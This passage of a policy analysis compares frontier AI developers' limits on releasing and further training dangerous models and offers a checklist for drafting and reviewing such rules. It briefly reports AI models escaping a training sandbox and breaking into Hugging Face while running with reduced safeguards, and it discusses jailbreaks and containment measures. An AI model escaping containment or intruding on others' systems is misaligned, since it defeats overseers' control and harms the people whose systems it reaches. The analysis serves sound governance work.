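Microsoft's limit on release is also close to OpenAI's. Microsoft applies safeguards so that a model's risk stays at medium. It told the OECD that it may deploy models rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards, according to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OpenAI abandoned this kind of limit in April 2025. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* still has all four levels and adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities Microsoft tracks.

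Microsoft applies the same limit to development and deployment, whereas OpenAI set a higher limit for development. If Microsoft finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause both until safeguards improve. Suppose a model is still rated high for biological risk after each company has tried every safeguard it knows. Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI could not release the model but could keep making it more capable, while Microsoft would have to pause both release and development.

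Microsoft's rule is therefore stricter as written, but it is harder to tell when the pause should begin. OpenAI's limit applied once a model received a certain score, whereas Microsoft's applies once the company concludes that it cannot reduce a risk enough. Microsoft might continue developing the model for months while it looks for a solution, so a reviewer would need to know when the company stopped expecting its safeguards to work.

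### Limits on release alone, and a Chinese alternative

Amazon has one set of thresholds, covering weapons, hacking and automated AI research. When a model crosses one, Amazon adds safeguards and tests the model again, much as OpenAI did for its post-mitigation score in 2023. If the safeguards do not work well enough, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has better ones, but it makes no similar promise about development. This is a serious omission for automated research, where much of the danger comes from a company's own use of the model.

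xAI's limit is the easiest to check because it has figures. It accepts a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. But these figures measure how a model behaves and not what it is able to do. A model could pass the first by refusing reliably, even if it would be very dangerous once someone got past the refusals. The second is lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

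Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a joint framework in July 2025. Its yellow lines are early warnings and its red lines mark intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, developers can release a model as usual. Between the two lines, they should strengthen the model's safeguards and control its release. Above the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

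This arrangement is closer to OpenAI's 2023 rule than Microsoft's is, because it restricts release before development. It also includes the early warning that Stein-Perlman found missing from OpenAI's text. But the phrase "development, deployment or both" leaves open whether a model above the red line could stay in training as long as nobody released it. A drafter would need to settle this, because the answer determines whether there is a development limit.

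### Was OpenAI's rule the template?

OpenAI's scale was probably a model for Microsoft's. The matching definitions and the shared limit of medium after safeguards are much stronger evidence of this than the shared labels of low, medium, high and critical, which the software industry had long used to rate security flaws. Microsoft was also unusually close to OpenAI. By October 2023, two months before OpenAI published its framework, the two companies had a joint board to review advanced models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. Companies that review the same models have a practical reason to rate them on similar scales. This does not prove that Microsoft's drafters worked from OpenAI's text, and Microsoft did not adopt the separate, higher limit for development.

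Meta adopted separate limits for deployment and development 14 months after OpenAI, so its framework is the best evidence that the approach spread. Its three risk levels also resemble the upper three of OpenAI's. But Meta based its thresholds on disaster scenarios instead of capabilities, and a developer could set separate limits without copying OpenAI. Releasing a model exposes it to far more people than training it does, so it makes sense to stop release at a lower level of risk than development.

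In 2023, OpenAI encouraged others in the industry to adopt similar safety frameworks, but it did not specifically ask them to adopt this pair of limits. Anthropic similarly wrote in 2024 that its goal from the start had been to offer an example that others might draw on.

Anthropic also has a stronger claim than OpenAI to have started the practice. Its policy appeared three months before OpenAI's and already included a pause in training. METR had proposed such policies earlier in 2023. Mowshowitz, although critical of the 2026 rewrite, credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks. Google DeepMind pairs security measures with deployment measures, which looks more like Anthropic's two standards than OpenAI's two scores.

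#### The Seoul commitments

A third possible source is an agreement that OpenAI signed with most of its competitors. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

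The commitment's wording puts development and deployment under a single condition. Microsoft's promise to "pause development and deployment" and Google DeepMind's test for "further development or deployment" do the same, whereas OpenAI set separate limits. The commitment allowed companies to set separate limits, as Meta did, but did not require them to.

The timing also suggests that the Seoul summit prompted some developers to publish. The signatories agreed to define their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, Google DeepMind its second version on 4 February, and Microsoft its first that same month. Google DeepMind had published its first version four days before the Seoul summit, so the deadline cannot explain why it began. But if OpenAI's example had been enough to make Meta and Microsoft act, they would probably have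 done so during the preceding year. The deadline explains the timing of their frameworks but not the content.

Four more companies later joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, bringing the total to 20, and twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Amazon and xAI signed the commitments, which cover development as well as deployment, but METR found no condition for halting development in either company's framework.

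#### Influence in both directions

Developers also worked on their frameworks together. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the current approaches of the forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and suggests that shared practices could help settle open questions such as what to compare a model with. The report appeared in June 2025, too late to have shaped the first versions of these frameworks, but this kind of cooperation makes it harder to trace later similarities to one company.

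Regulation has a similar effect. Microsoft added "loss of control" and "harmful manipulation" in February 2026, and OpenAI used both terms in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the same two risks, so both companies may have followed it. Under the code, developers should also continue with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable, a single test like the one in the Seoul commitments.

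OpenAI also borrowed from its competitors. It drew on Meta's criteria for choosing which risks to track. In April 2025, it compared its new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports to reports with almost the same names that Anthropic had introduced six months earlier.

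## How to write or check a rule with two limits

OpenAI stated its original two limits in one sentence. Most of the later disputes were about points that sentence left open, such as whether internal use counts as deployment and what a developer must stop doing during a halt. A drafter can settle these points in advance, and a reviewer can check for any that were missed.

### How far apart the limits should stand

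Developers have good reason to set the development limit higher than the release limit. In most misuse scenarios, the harm is caused by an outsider who needs access to the model. A novice who wants to make a weapon gets no help from a model that outsiders can't use. A developer that withholds a model still has to contain it, but can postpone much of the work of preventing public misuse.

Research on a withheld model can also make it safer. Developers usually add refusals through further training, and they need a working model to test which jailbreaks defeat those refusals. If both limits were the same, with no exception for safety work, a developer would have to stop developing the model just when it most needed this training.

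However, a model can cause several kinds of harm without being released. Someone can steal its weights, or staff can give it broad permissions on the company's own systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their most capable systems for themselves, and a wide gap between the two limits would leave little to restrain how those systems are used.

Testing is risky too, because testers often reduce a model's safeguards to see its full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

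The right gap between the two limits therefore depends on the dangerous ability. A gap is easiest to justify for biological weapons, where a withheld model mainly needs protection from theft and from a few malicious insiders. It is hardest to justify for automated AI research, because the developer is the user most likely to speed up that research dangerously. There, the limit on internal use could reasonably be stricter than the limit on release. Hacking falls in between, since a model can attack outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

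The gap between the two limits should also reflect how quickly models improve. If one training run takes a model past both limits, the gap is too narrow for the developer to prepare. If several generations of models stay between the limits with no change in the developer's duties, the gap is probably too wide, or needs an intermediate level with stricter security.

### Capability or risk after safeguards

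A limit can apply to what a model can do or to the risk that remains after safeguards are added. The remaining risk is closer to what the public cares about, and measuring it rewards developers for building good safeguards. But it is much harder to measure. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI's 2023 method of retesting the safeguarded model "totally inadequate" because it doesn't account for jailbreaks.

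Testing capability avoids this problem and makes models easier to compare. But it does not show whether a release is safe, so the drafter also needs a standard for the safeguards. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" helps little because, as Stein-Perlman points out, it would be necessary and sufficient at any level of danger.

A rule works better if duties begin at a set level of capability and safeguards have to meet a separate, measurable standard. For hacking, that standard might be how many hours skilled testers need to find a jailbreak and how quickly the developer blocks it. The right measure depends on the harm. Stein-Perlman doubts that counting past jailbreaks shows much about a sophisticated team that repeatedly breaks a new model. If one such team could cause a catastrophe, a low average rate of misuse doesn't show that the safeguards are adequate.

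Capability thresholds need the same precision. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it enables novices to create known threats, but Stein-Perlman notes that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. A drafter could specify the group, the task and how much the model must raise the group's success rate.

The developer's own reports usually reveal a poor choice here. Under a limit on remaining risk, the warning sign is a model that scores close to zero with safeguards while outside testers keep breaking them. Under a capability limit, the warning sign is a developer that always finds its safeguards sufficient and never explains what result would have made them insufficient.

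### Which stages the rule covers

"Development" and "deployment" are too broad to distinguish the different things a company does with a model, so the table divides that work into five stages, each with its own dangers.

| Stage | Main danger | What a drafter could require |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Theft of the weights; a model that uses tools in unintended ways | Isolation, protected weights and scheduled tests |
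| Testing | A model with reduced safeguards escapes the test | No route to the internet, live monitoring and a fast way to stop the model |
| Internal use | A model or an employee misuses access to company systems | An alignment test before use, narrow permissions and monitoring |
| Hosted access | Customers misuse the model, or it causes harm while working for them | Refusals, monitoring, vetting of users and the power to withdraw access |
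| Downloadable weights | Anyone can remove safeguards or train the model further | Tests on versions that the developer has retrained for misuse |

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its practices gives examples of such measures. The company trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, a figure that an inspector could check in an afternoon.

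The drafter must also decide which models the rule covers. OpenAI uses legal thresholds for computing power in its Frontier Governance Framework but not in its Preparedness Framework. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can miss a small model that learned its skills from a larger one. The 2025 Preparedness Framework covers such distilled models if their abilities increase unexpectedly. It also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and changes to an existing model such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

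The gaps tend to show after an accident, when the company and its critics disagree about whether the model was being developed, tested or deployed. A drafter can avoid much of this disagreement by assigning every activity to at least one stage and applying the strictest relevant conditions when an activity belongs to more than one.

### What triggers a limit

The simplest trigger is a test result above the threshold. It gives outsiders a clear event to look for, but it comes after the model has the dangerous ability. Triggering the rule on a forecast leaves more time to prepare. OpenAI explained in 2023 that some safeguards, such as stronger security, take a long time to put in place. But a developer can avoid the duty by making an optimistic forecast or none at all, so the rule should require a dated forecast before each major training run.

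The most cautious trigger is the developer's failure to rule out a capability. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, which controls the model and the tests. It can also make the label less informative, because a model that barely fails the test and one far beyond the threshold may both count as High, so the developer should publish the evidence as well as the rating.

Stein-Perlman's proposed safety buffer would add to each test result a cautious estimate of what better testing would reveal, because the tests are meant to establish an upper bound. He also thinks a buffer would be better than rushing every test before a release that the company does not intend to delay.

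A rule can combine these triggers, so that a forecast starts work on safeguards and failure to rule out the capability imposes the limit. The 2025 framework includes the first step, since OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. A reviewer should be suspicious if a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability but does not say whether its duties have begun.

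### What stops, what continues and what ends a halt

A complete halt is the easiest kind of limit to check, since any further training of the model breaks it, but it also rules out safety training. An exception for safety work, like the one in OpenAI's 2023 rule, invites arguments about the purpose of each training run.

A drafter could define the exception by its results. The rule might let the developer study the model and train it to refuse, as long as the developer repeats the capability test after each round and stops if the score rises by more than a fixed amount. The developer could still improve abilities that the test misses, but a reviewer could check the scores instead of relying on the developer's stated intentions.

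In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called pausing deployment or development "the last resort (but potentially necessary)" and asked its Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This bias against halts is reasonable for ordinary decisions, but it conflicts with the purpose of a development limit, which is to decide in advance that some results are serious enough to stop work.

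In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI suggests a different starting point, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, like those Google DeepMind prepares before a release. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

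OpenAI's suggestion would require a case for continuing each training run, even if no test has produced an alarming result. Under the more usual halt clause, training continues until someone finds that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice, so a reviewer cannot yet treat it as a binding rule.

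A safety case would also be suitable evidence for ending a halt. The drafter should require the developer to write down what the case must prove before seeing the results. If a developer restarts training first and publishes its standard later, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard guided the decision or was written to fit it. OpenAI's 2023 condition was dependable evidence that a model would not begin critical-level tasks uninstructed. Stein-Perlman thought that meeting this condition literally would almost be enough for safety, but OpenAI did not explain how anyone could tell whether it had been met or how certain they had to be.

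### Who decides and who checks

Company leaders can decide quickly and have access to the evidence, but they bear the cost of a delayed release. A drafter can reduce this conflict of interest by requiring a second body, such as the board, to agree before the company releases a model above the lower limit or further trains one above the higher limit. Requiring agreement beforehand is a stronger check than a power to reverse the leaders' decision afterwards.

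Outside checks depend on what the checker can see. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, and it noted that Anthropic's own report relied heavily on such evidence. Readers could therefore tell where they were relying on METR's judgement of material they could not inspect.

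A company may not carry out the audits and tests its framework promises. Stein-Perlman claims that OpenAI ignored its 2023 commitments to audit its scores and to test versions fine-tuned for misuse. Anyone checking a framework should therefore look for each promised test in the system card and ask the company about any that are missing.

Security is especially hard to judge from general principles such as "least privilege", which means giving each person only the access they need. Stein-Perlman wants developers to publish the results of attempted break-ins and to say which attackers they do and don't expect to withstand. A company may need to withhold technical details, but it can usually publish these facts without helping attackers.

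Staff can also notice breaches, and the 2025 framework lets OpenAI's employees request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and report possible violations. In 2023 OpenAI recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how its procedures would hold up under business pressure. A drafter could use such a drill to find out whether the company can stop a training run on short notice and who must agree to it.

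### One developer or all of them

A developer can adopt its own limits without waiting for anyone else, but it may fall behind less careful competitors if it halts. Anthropic rewrote its policy for this reason, and OpenAI's clause on marginal risk also ties its safeguards to what competitors do.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

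The proposal lacks most of what a reviewer would need. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) more harshly called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism holds until developers agree on a number, although OpenAI does say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

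#### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. At each step, the model gives a probability *p* to the token, or piece of text, that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4.

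OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. This would be a development limit, since a developer can measure perplexity after pretraining and before any release. Unlike the High and Critical thresholds, it would track general ability rather than whether a model can hack or help make a weapon.

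Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds.

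That omission matters in practice because two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3, scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a cap would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods.

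Figures from other models support Kaplan's objection. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A cap just beyond GPT-4's level could therefore have allowed OpenAI to build GPT-5.2. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models of equal perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

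Developers could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which makes it difficult to compare companies. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared dataset for testing.

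Their larger worry is that companies can keep discovering better training methods while a cap is in force, without using them on their largest models. Once the cap ends, companies could use those methods to catch up very quickly, as could any company that breaks the cap earlier. They would prefer to limit this research too, but they support a perplexity cap with an independent judge because it would gain time and give developers a standard to improve.

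Kaplan's objection is a stronger argument against using perplexity alone than against using it at all. A joint rule could combine a perplexity cap with tests of the finished model's dangerous abilities, so that developers couldn't avoid the limit by shifting effort to reinforcement learning. Someone would also need access to every participant's results. OpenAI wants governments to help with monitoring and coordination and has promised concrete proposals. Until those exist, each developer still needs its own limits. A joint rule will be failing if each company uses another's exceptions to justify its own.

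### One model under two kinds of rule

In this invented example, a developer gives its model 100 hacking tasks at each of three checkpoints. For simplicity, the score alone decides the level. High starts at 40% and Critical at 70%, and anything below 40% counts as medium or lower under the 2023-style rule. Without safeguards, the model solves 22%, then 41%, then 63%, and the developer forecasts that the next training run will reach 75%. When trained to refuse harmful requests, the model solves 5%, 12% and 20% at the same checkpoints.

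| Point | 2023-style rule | 2025-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Release and further training allowed | Below High, so neither limit applies |
| 41% | Stronger security required; release allowed, because the safeguarded score is 12%; training continues | High security controls required; release allowed only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; misalignment safeguards needed for large-scale internal use; training continues |
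| 63% | Same duties as at 41% | Same duties as at 41% |
| Forecast of 75% | Training waits for safeguards that will keep the score below 70%, and for evidence that the model will not start critical-level tasks uninstructed | Extra safeguards required during development, but the instruction to halt does not yet apply |
| 70% reached in the next run | Training continues if those safeguards work; release allowed if the safeguarded score is below 40% | Training halts until the developer has specified safeguards and security controls for Critical; those must also sufficiently reduce the risk |

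The rules first differ at 41%. Under the 2023-style rule, a retest score of 12% is enough for release. Under the 2025-style rule, the developer also has to consider jailbreaks, monitoring and who will have access, so the 12% score alone isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

**When the developer tests matters as much as the threshold.** If the score rises steadily during the next run, the model reaches 70% about 58% of the way through. A test at the halfway point would give 69%, which is still High. If the next test came only at the end, the developer would discover that the model was Critical only after finishing the run it was supposed to halt. The developer can use the forecast to decide roughly when to run an extra test.

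Chance also affects the result. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate on such tasks at the third checkpoint is about 54% to 72%. If the limit applies whenever the developer can't rule out Critical, the developer has to stop there. With 1,000 tasks and the same score, the range narrows to about 60% to 66%, and the developer could justify continuing. A cautious trigger therefore gives developers a reason to test better, although a larger test does not reveal abilities that poor prompting has hidden.

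The model gained 19 points between the first two checkpoints and 22 between the next two. At that pace, it would cross the 30-point gap in less than two checkpoint intervals, so the developer should be writing its Critical standard by the time the model scores 41%.

### The same model with downloadable weights

Now suppose the developer plans to let anyone download the weights. Users can train the refusals away, so the safeguarded scores of 5%, 12% and 20% return to 22%, 41% and 63%. A retest before release would measure a safeguard that an attacker can remove.

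| Checkpoint | Score of a hosted version with refusals | Score after a user removes the refusals | Release of the weights under a 2023-style rule | Release of the weights under a 2025-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 22% | Allowed, unless retraining for misuse raises the score to 40% | Allowed, with the same condition |
| Second | 12% | 41% | Not allowed | Not allowed unless some safeguard survives the download |
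| Third | 20% | 63% | Not allowed | Not allowed unless some safeguard survives the download |

Under the 2025-style rule, the usual arguments about refusals, monitoring and trusted users fail once anyone can alter a private copy of the model. The developer might still argue that removing dangerous material from the training data has made the model less capable. This safeguard still works after the model is downloaded, but it should already have lowered the model's score when tested without refusals, so it cannot be counted again. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss also suggests that filtering the training data can have little effect.

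A model's score with refusals removed is only the minimum that an attacker could achieve. If further training on hacking added 20 points, even the first checkpoint would reach 42% and count as High. A drafter could require that the released model's score, plus the largest gain the developer can produce through retraining, stay below the High threshold. The first checkpoint would then pass only if that gain were less than 18 points.

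Releasing a model's weights also affects the development limit. While the weights are private, isolation and access controls can protect a model in training, so the developer has the same duties before the next run as for a hosted model. After a release, other people can train the model past 70% without following the developer's rule, so the decision to release a downloadable model has to take account of both limits.

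### Questions for checking a published framework

METR's survey shows which frameworks include a condition for halting development, but finding such a clause is only a start. These questions help to show whether it would work:

1. For each dangerous ability, at what level does release stop, and at what level does development stop?
2. Does the developer measure the model without safeguards, and what result would make the safeguards inadequate?
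3. Which clauses cover testing and internal use?
4. Do the developer's duties begin with a forecast, a test result or a failure to rule out the capability?
5. Will the developer test often enough to notice a crossing before a training run ends?
6. What work can continue during a halt, and how could an outsider tell if the developer did anything else?
7. Did the developer write the standard for resuming work before it saw the evidence?
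8. Who besides the chief executive must agree to proceed, and which outside reviewers can see the unpublished results?
9. If people can download the weights, has the developer tested versions retrained for misuse?
10. Can the developer loosen a limit because of a competitor, or rewrite it after seeing a model's score, without telling the public?
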